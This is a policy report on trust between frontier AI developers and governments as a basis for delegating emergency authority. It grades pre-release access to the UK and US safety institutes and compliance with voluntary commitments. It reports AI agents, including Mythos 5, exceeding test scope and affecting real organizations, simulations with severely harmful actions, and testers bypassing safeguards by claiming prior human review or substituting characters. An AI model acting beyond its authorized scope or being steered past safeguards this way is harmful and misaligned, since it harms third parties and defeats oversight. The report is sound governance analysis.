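# Trust between frontier AI developers and governments as a measure of readiness for an AI emergency

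## What authority would be delegated, and why trust matters to it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The five named most often are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta (owner of Facebook) and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). Many of their models now work as agents, programs that act on computers and networks for long stretches with little supervision. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked them to do. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain such a system, with consequences that could be catastrophic.

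An emergency of this kind would require decisions within hours, perhaps minutes, and the staff of the company that built the system would usually be able to act first. A government can require the company to ask before acting, which would delay the response, or it can delegate authority by giving permission in advance. Delegating authority requires trust, meaning a willingness to rely on the company's judgment and good faith when no official can check either.

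The company likewise has to decide whether to act on an official's word before it sees the reasons. The official may tell it to switch off a profitable service or to hand over evidence of its own failure. Crisis readiness (the joint ability of developers and governments to detect an emergency, share facts, decide and act in time) therefore depends partly on how much trust each side has earned. Where an arrangement needs more trust than the parties' record supports, the gap is a trust deficit.

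### Five decisions and who controls them

The closest thing to an official list of the decisions is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST (the US standards agency), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the federal cyber defense agency). ("Super intelligence", or SI, here means ordinary AI; it is President Trump's preferred term, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).) The practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The definition excludes attacks in which an outsider feeds the agent malicious instructions, because someone did instruct the agent. An emergency could begin either way, and it would require five decisions: whether to halt a training run, whether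 to withdraw a model already in use, whom to warn, what technical evidence to share, and when to resume.

The developer, or the cloud company whose data center it rents, has the physical means to halt a training run. The agencies want developers to build the means to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity before they need it. Officials have no comparable switch. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they could cut the electricity instead, and found that neither federal nor state authorities could do so both swiftly and lawfully. Even a valid order might fail, because officials would first have to locate the hardware, and on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that severed their grid connection. If the company will not act, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route. A bipartisan bill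 of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, but it has not become law. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who would use them, on what, and when.

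A company can easily withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls by cutting off access. Withdrawal is close to impossible once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anybody may hold a copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, dates the developer's loss of control from the moment of publication. The US government does have leverage over models that stay on company servers. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts how this leverage led to two of the most capable American models going offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s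 Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. American officials therefore seem to have more power over who may use a finished model than over what happens during a training run. But export controls exist to govern what foreigners get, so they are an imprecise tool for an emergency at home.

Warning those affected falls first to the developer, whose logs should show which outside systems its agent touched. Sometimes the victim will know before the company does, which is presumably why the agencies ask developers to set up channels for incoming reports from third parties. Nobody needs a legal power to issue a warning. A duty is another matter: the federal practices include coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public, and all of that is voluntary. (Some state and foreign laws do impose reporting duties.)

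The company holds almost all the technical evidence, including the record of what the agent did, the model itself and the monitoring output. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous, multidirectional exchange of safety knowledge from incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated authority. In an emergency, officials need engineers to answer questions as they arise, before anyone is sure what happened. A court can compel a company to produce records, but seldom that quickly.

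The interests of the company and the government diverge most over when to resume. The company loses money and ground to its rivals every day it is halted, while much of the harm from a premature restart could fall on other people. The agencies advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before resuming. This advice isn't binding, so a company that halted voluntarily can generally restart when it chooses. If the government forced the halt, the government decides when the company can restart.

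Officials therefore have little formal authority to delegate on the first decision, because a company needs no permission to stop its own training run. By agreeing in advance, a government would give up its claim to a say, which matters most when the company wants to resume or judges an incident too small to mention.

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that developers' safety policies include internal triggers and named decision bodies, but it finds no response plan that extends beyond a single company and no actor with authority across all the domains a crisis would affect. The important conversations in a crisis would then take place for the first time, or among participants who don't know how the others reason. In May 2026, more than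 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed such incidents at a federal workshop. The resulting list of future work in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### The institutes on the government side

Two public bodies do much of the technical work with the developers, and both have changed names, so searching the record requires knowing the old names too. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025; the abbreviation UK AISI fits both. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands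 its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the new center was to focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains the more convenient label.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISI's tasks are to act as industry's main contact in the US government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The listed tasks don't include giving companies orders, and UK AISI is not a regulator either. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, ABC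 News reported.

Other American offices might also respond in an emergency. The NSA and CISA co-wrote the October practices. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs a White House task force on the subject, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, and Michael of the Pentagon sits on it. A company may reasonably wonder which office has the authority to direct it.

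Trust could matter a good deal when authority is delegated. Chatham House, the London policy institute, compared three earlier crises and concluded that authority tends to concentrate temporarily in each. It found that decisions come fast where people accept that authority as legitimate, and that the response fragments or stalls where they contest it. One of the three was WannaCry, the 2017 malware outbreak that hit more than a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Yet the newly established National Cyber Security Centre managed to coordinate the response because others followed it for its technical credibility rather than its formal power. This is somewhat encouraging for an institute that has no formal power.

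### Mission command

Armies have long faced decisions that cannot wait for the person entitled to make them. They handle these through mission command, in which a commander states the aim and lets subordinates choose how to reach it. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, traces the practice to Prussian reformers who noticed, after Napoleon beat them at Jena, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. In April 1864, for example, Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up Johnston's army and get as far as possible into the enemy's interior. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked him to send it. Sherman replied within days with a plan that showed Grant he had understood the aim.

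The U.S. Army lists seven principles of mission command. Competence, mutual trust and shared understanding describe the people, and the other four describe how authority passes between them. The commander's intent states the purpose and the desired end state, ideally in one short paragraph. Mission orders specify results and leave the method open. Disciplined initiative means following the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then acting within the commander's intent. Risk acceptance means deciding without perfect information, after reducing hazards where possible.

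The first three must exist before communications fail. Commanders judge competence to decide how far to trust a subordinate with a loosely worded order, and they delegate more to those who have shown skill and judgment. Trust comes slowly, and the Army sees few shortcuts to it. It expects soldiers to believe in a leader's values only once they have seen them in action, in training or in operations. Shared understanding lets a subordinate work out what the commander would want in a case the order did not cover, and the Army considers decentralized execution impossible without it. That understanding fades unless people keep talking. To build all three in advance, the Army wants subordinates to practice initiative in training, where errors do less harm, and wants commanders to support subordinates who make mistakes in good faith.

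Even so, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and he keeps some decisions for himself. How tightly he should control the others depends on, among other things, the risk, the legal and ethical ambiguity, and how much trust and shared understanding already exist. A subordinate who has time reports what he intends to do and then does it unless the commander forbids it, but if he cannot reach the commander, he acts without checking first.

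The Army's practice of mission command falls short of its doctrine. Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported that, while the Army was revising that doctrine, a general conceded that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". These soldiers all served in the same army and shared a chain of command.

### Where a company differs from a subordinate

A frontier developer shares neither with the officials who might call it. The U.S. Army distinguishes military commanders from other leaders and managers by their legal authority to enforce orders, and an American official has no such authority readily available for most of the five decisions. The manual's category of "unified action partners", which includes parts of the private sector, fits companies better than "subordinate". The Army plans, coordinates and synchronizes with these partners but does not claim to command them.

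A company also has owners who expect a return and competitors who gain if it alone stops. Mengesha argues that developers resist spelling out their triggers partly because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and rivals. A captain has no comparable reason to hide from his colonel what he would do if the bridge were destroyed.

Developers and governments also lack a shared history. Soldiers from different units who have never met can extend each other some basic trust because they learned the same doctrine and use the same terms. Developers and governments have barely begun to build that common ground. The October practices are a start, since they define "incident" and "near miss" and recommend drills. AI governance would have to build trust and compatible procedures before a disaster, whereas older fields such as nuclear safety, as Mengesha points out, built them over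 decades and often after disasters.

The comparison holds only for the sequence, in which competence, trust and understanding come before authority. A government that delegates authority first is still answerable to the public for the result, but it lacks a commander's means of correcting a subordinate who gets it wrong.

### Three grounds of trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They take care to separate it from two things that resemble it. Cooperation can happen without trust, for instance when a third party stands ready to punish betrayal. A company that complies because it fears export controls has shown that the threat works, and not much about itself. Predictability falls short as well. A boss who always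 "shoots the messenger" is perfectly predictable, and nobody brings him bad news. (The same would go for a government that punished every company that reported an incident.)

Trust in this sense rests on how one party perceives the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. A developer's engineers may know better than anyone how to contain their own model but have no idea what its sudden withdrawal would do to a hospital that relies on it. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. People infer it from a consistent past, from what others report, and from the match between words and deeds. Consistency alone is not enough, because most officials would not credit a firm with integrity for always putting profit first.

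Mayer and colleagues give no formula for combining the three. A serious lack of any one can undermine trust, but some trust may survive a moderate lack, and they don't specify how low each can go. They expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence builds up only through direct dealings. Governments and frontier developers have dealt closely with each other for only a few years, so if the model holds for them, kept and broken promises should count for more at this stage than professions of goodwill. The model also includes the trusting party's propensity to trust, so two officials can read the same record carefully and still disagree.

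It is unclear whether any of this applies to companies and governments. The model describes one person's trust in another within an organization, and benevolence in particular fits a mentor better than a corporation. The closest thing to benevolence that outsiders can observe is a company sacrificing some of its own interests for public safety when nothing compels it to. Companies and governments also change leaders, so trusting one partly means trusting whoever will lead it next.

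The developer is also vulnerable, because handing over the logs of its own failure risks leaks, lawsuits and an advantage for its rivals. It will ask whether officials can understand what they receive, whether they might use the emergency to punish one company or favor another, and whether they will keep to their own rules. Outsiders cannot read some of the American rules. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, complained that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to the text.

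### Six indicators and a grading rule

The public record offers no direct view of anyone's ability, benevolence or integrity. It does contain six kinds of evidence that bear on them.

| Indicator | What to look for | Ground of trust it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether UK AISI and CAISI could test models before release, as developers promised | Integrity of the developer; ability of the institutes |
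| Commitments | Whether companies kept public promises that no law enforces | Integrity |
| Lobbying | Whether companies seek from lawmakers what they endorse in public | Integrity, and benevolence where their interests and the public's conflict |
| Control of the company | Who can overrule or replace the people who made the promises | Benevolence, and whether integrity outlasts a change of leadership |
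| Incident reporting | The notification delay, from an incident to the moment the responsible officials know of it | Ability to detect; integrity in telling |
| Government conduct | Whether officials understand the technology, act even-handedly and keep their word | All three, seen from the company's side |

Access, commitments and lobbying are mainly evidence of a developer's integrity, which is appropriate when the relationship is new. Only incident reporting gives much evidence of a developer's ability in an emergency, but a late report can mean either that the company noticed the incident late or that it noticed and kept quiet.

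Grading an item in the record means asking what the party promised, what it then did, how well the documents establish both, and what else could explain the conduct. The last question matters because trust differs from cooperation, and a promise kept to the party's own disadvantage is much stronger evidence than one kept under threat or without sacrifice. An item is strong evidence when the promise was precise, the outcome is clear, someone other than the interested party documented it, and the rival explanations are weak. It is moderate evidence if one of these conditions fails and weak if two or more fail. The same test applies to broken promises. A grade describes only past conduct. Whether it predicts conduct in a crisis, and how much authority it would justify delegating, are separate questions.

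ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI, the American institute, had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The halt is clear enough and independently documented. It deprived developers and the public of information, but it is weak evidence of bad faith, because NIST does not list publication among the center's tasks, and political pressure, new priorities or staff departures could each explain it.

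## Checking whether safety institutes got the access they were promised

Pre-deployment access lets outside testers examine a model before its release. In an emergency, testers who have already tried to break a model's safeguards know something about how it fails and don't have to rely solely on what the developer tells them. Grading a developer on access requires knowing what it promised and whether the testers got the model. Much of the argument since 2023 has been about what developers promised, although it seems harder to find out whether testers got the model, because companies keep unreleased models secret.

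### The promise of November 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer British researchers early access to new models, according to Morrison in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. He went further in November at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, saying that like-minded governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

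The published text is much softer. The chair's statement on the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten companies among the participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. No company committed to giving UK AISI a model. The only milestone was for the institute to have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models.

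In the statement, governments also accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Countries where people only use a model kept their own responsibility to protect their citizens. Still, an American company could reasonably conclude that it should go to the US government first.

Official descriptions were firmer than the statement. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government web page that introduces the statement, states that the participants "have agreed to collaborate" on testing. In its press release, the UK government (2023) announced that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan". Judged by Sunak's speech, a promise was broken, but it is hard to find any promise in the statement. The statement is the better guide, though it is the chair's summary and not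 a contract. Sunak may have had private assurances that went further, but nobody has published them.

### Politico's report and the dispute over it

In April 2024 Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without having given UK AISI access for testing. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 in March without such a test. Only London-based Google DeepMind had given the institute access before a release.

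Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Clark has since sounded warmer. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, published by the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, quotes him calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". CEPA shares Clegg's worry that competing national standards could leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping tests.

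Many people concluded that the companies had broken their word. Skeptics looked for the commitment, found only the chair's statement, and replied that no company had made a definite promise. They also worried that punishing companies for breaking promises they never made would give them less reason to keep their actual promises.

The best answer to the skeptics is that the companies must have known officials believed there was a commitment, yet none of them seems to have corrected the prime minister. Letting a convenient misunderstanding stand is a fault, though a smaller one than breaking an explicit promise. In the companies' defense, they were still negotiating with the institute over what access would mean, and contradicting its founder in public would have been awkward.

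The episode is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. The promise was imprecise, and Clark's practical difficulty is a plausible rival explanation, so two of the four conditions for strong evidence fail. The outcome is reasonably clear for Anthropic, since Clark didn't dispute it, and less clear for OpenAI and Meta, where it rests on unnamed sources. Google DeepMind's early cooperation earns it only a little credit, because a company based in London has its own reasons to please the British government. (It also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without giving the institute access first, according to Time's *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*.)

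A grader needs a promise from the company itself that specifies the tester, the models covered, how long before release the tester gets them, and whether the tester can switch off the safeguards. The Bletchley statement meets none of these requirements.

### The American agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the American safety institute that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Because each company made its own promise to a specific tester, there is much less room to argue about whether a promise exists. No law backed these agreements. As late as September 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that no rulebook bound developers to share their models for evaluation.

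In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the institute, by then called CAISI, unreleased versions of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently renegotiated their agreements with it. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), every major American lab was now taking part, but Meta was not among the five.

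By that point CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. That number is hard to use because it doesn't show how many of the tests came before a release, how many releases went untested, or how long the testers had. Developers sometimes supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that CAISI could probe for national security risks, which is a better sign that the access was real. In earlier work on Anthropic's models, testers got past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by substituting characters in the text. SecureWorld reported that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

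CAISI has no permanent legal standing and cannot block a release, so a company could launch a model despite an alarming result. When the last three companies signed, the administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make pre-release review mandatory. However, the White House's August framework on models' hacking abilities is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

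The institutes' lack of a veto over releases may matter less for crisis readiness than for preventing emergencies. Officials responding to an emergency mostly need to be familiar with the model already, and access can give them that familiarity even if they can't block its release.

Companies also have selfish reasons to sign. A security executive quoted by SecureWorld pointed out that taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. The prospect of a mandatory review gave companies another motive. Outsiders also can't tell which releases each company submitted. The agreements are therefore still weak evidence of any one company's integrity, although the promises behind them are far better than those of 2023.

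### What the British government won't disclose

In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked the UK government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where possible.

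Some secrecy is defensible, because news that the institute is testing a model could tip off competitors that a launch is near. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling how often each company provides access. The government doesn't apply its rule consistently, either. In September 2026, when it wanted to show that the institute was still getting models, a spokesperson volunteered the name of one. Since good news may therefore come from ministers and bad news from leaks, a grader should not treat the absence of an announcement as evidence either way.

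### The Mythos 5.1 case

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. UK AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

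On September 1 Anthropic released an improved model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users only. METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research. But the Financial Times reported that UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch. The institute could presumably try Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but Fable's safeguards would block some of what cyber testers most want to measure.

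The Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) called it a first for Anthropic. Neither description fits what Politico reported about Claude 3 in 2024. Anthropic seems instead to have broken a habit it had formed since then.

A second opinion would have been useful. In the system card Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. Its own simulations produced severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. (Anthropic cautioned that this test does not predict how the model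 behaves in the real world.)

The Cabinet Office did not criticize Anthropic. Its spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. "Because they're American companies", the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review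 before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

### Why Anthropic may have withheld it

The main facts are well established. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The government itself disclosed the GPT-6 Astra test, and unnamed officials on both sides of the Atlantic described the American request. But nobody has established that the request caused Anthropic to leave UK AISI out.

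The US government probably did play a part in Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's launch announcement said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that the White House ordered companies in September to stop sharing models, and that Anthropic restricted access as a result. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, which leaves almost no time for a September order to have prompted the restriction. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far.

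If US testing came first for every frontier model, it is unclear how the British institute got GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week. Perhaps American testers had already finished with Astra, since the request concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban. Mythos 5 is also a precedent for British access. eWeek noted that Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organizations after a US government review, yet UK AISI was still able to test it.

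Another possible cause is an accident in the institute's laboratory. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test and taken actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, and it might reasonably have hesitated to send the same testers a stronger hacking model a month later. However, The Next Web reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken unauthorized actions in the institute's tests, and OpenAI still gave the institute Astra.

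According to the Financial Times, British officials suspected more broadly that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration. There is little evidence that the companies as a group were doing this. OpenAI gave Britain a model at almost the same time, and within days ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5, though not its successor.

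### Access at later releases

On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These releases didn't settle whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception, although The Next Web had suggested that the next launch would. The American request reportedly covered these models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), but neither company confirmed what it had done.

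On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed course and was again letting American developers share unreleased models with UK AISI. Butcher attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the evidence for the reversal is mostly one newspaper's account. Relations had evidently survived, since Anthropic and the institute both published separate investigations of the July accident on October 23.

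Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as an upgrade. The release was the natural occasion to check whether access had actually resumed, but public information does not show whether the institute tested the model before its release.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Did UK AISI have it first? | Who established this |
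|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos (first version) | April, to selected users | It had access within six days of the announcement at the latest | UK AISI, by publishing results |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Yes | Cabinet Office |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No | Financial Times; the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Unconfirmed; the US request reportedly covered them | Politico, from unnamed sources |
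| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Not publicly known | Nobody |

### Grading access that a government held back

Under the grading rule, the Mythos 5.1 case is weak evidence against Anthropic. The outcome is clear and people outside the company documented it. But Anthropic was departing from a voluntary practice and had made no precise public promise, and its own government's request is a strong alternative explanation. In June the same government had used export restrictions to cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models, so even a polite request carried some threat. Complying with it is therefore little evidence for or against the company's integrity, for the reason Mayer and colleagues gave when they distinguished cooperation from trust.

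A grader should therefore ask who decided to withhold access, and why, before marking a company down. If the company refused access that it had promised and was free to give, the refusal bears on its integrity. If its home government asked it to wait, the item belongs mainly under government conduct. If the company held back because it doubted that the institute could contain the model, the item bears on the institute's ability. In the Mythos 5.1 case, a government request seems the most likely reason, perhaps along with some doubt about containment.

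The motive hardly matters for Britain's readiness. Suppose a Mythos 5.1 agent had begun breaking into British hospital networks in mid-September. UK AISI would have had its results from Mythos 5 and whatever it had learned from the public version, but it would not itself have tested the model with its safeguards loosened. It would have needed answers from Anthropic, which might have wanted American approval before giving them. An ally can lose access to the facts this way even when it has done nothing wrong and the company would like to help.

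Putting American testing first also delays UK AISI, the stronger of the two institutes. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The United States could therefore miss useful warnings about its own models. Washington wants to secure American systems before others get a powerful hacking tool. That justifies some head start, but public accounts of the decision give no time limit.

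Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer for testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would help if a company were reluctant to give access, but it would help less if the US government were, because American developers would then face conflicting demands and their own government has more power over them. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects Washington to treat its lead in AI as a security asset, and he called "unserious" any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years. The October reversal suggests that he may be too pessimistic, although access restored through a minister's lobbying could be withdrawn again.

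Britain would be unwise to wait until an emergency to negotiate access. ENISA needed months of talks to get access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic had released the next version by the time ENISA's testers could start.

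## Checking whether voluntary commitments were kept

Besides promising safety institutes early access to their models, frontier developers have made voluntary commitments to governments to look for dangerous abilities in the models, protect them from theft and tell the public what they find. A company's record on these promises is about the most direct evidence of whether it does what it says. But the record is hard to assess because the commitments are loosely worded and the companies hold most of the evidence.

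### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, secure their model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

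*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. The promise to secure model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. The researchers looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the full team settled the rest by discussion.

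The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Meta was one of the 11, but its zero means less than it seems to because Meta published the weights of its main models anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the American safety institute. This is discouraging, since officials would need this kind of information in an emergency.

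Anthropic's score shows how the method works.

| Commitment | Anthropic's points | Why it lost or gained points |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Described internal and external tests across the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | Joined an industry forum and gave the US institute access to models |
| Weight security | 2 of 3 | Did not state that only staff who need the weights can reach them |
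| Third-party reporting | 2 of 2 | Paid outsiders to find flaws in its models |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Awarded by default, because it makes no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | Published capabilities, limits, uses and test results |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | No evidence on privacy or on empowering its trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Its courses taught people to use Claude and did not target students or workers |
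| Total | 24 of 30 | 80% |

Without the four default points, Anthropic would have 20 out of 26, or 77%. Half of its six misses concern education and good causes, which would hardly matter in an emergency. OpenAI missed only five indicators, but one, the program to detect insider threats, could matter a great deal. An official therefore can't tell from the ranking which company to trust more.

### What the scores can't show

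A company that protected its weights well and said nothing about it would score zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a careful company has good reason to keep its security private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reasonably reply that each security indicator was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could presumably disclose more without helping thieves. Still, a zero shows only that the company disclosed too little, and its weights may be safe.

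Companies that signed later also had less time before the cutoff. Apple had about five months. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. But both groups had at least 15 months, so the researchers suspect that the July group was already closer to complying.

The bar was also low. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. OpenAI earned full marks for third-party reporting at the end of 2024. In July of that year, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models, though reporting such problems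 was the point of the commitment. OpenAI may have widened the program between July and the end of the year. It also earned full marks for red-teaming, on yes-or-no indicators that couldn't measure whether the tests were rushed. The Washington Post reported that year that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

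A company can also score highly on a promise that changed nothing. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway as advertising.

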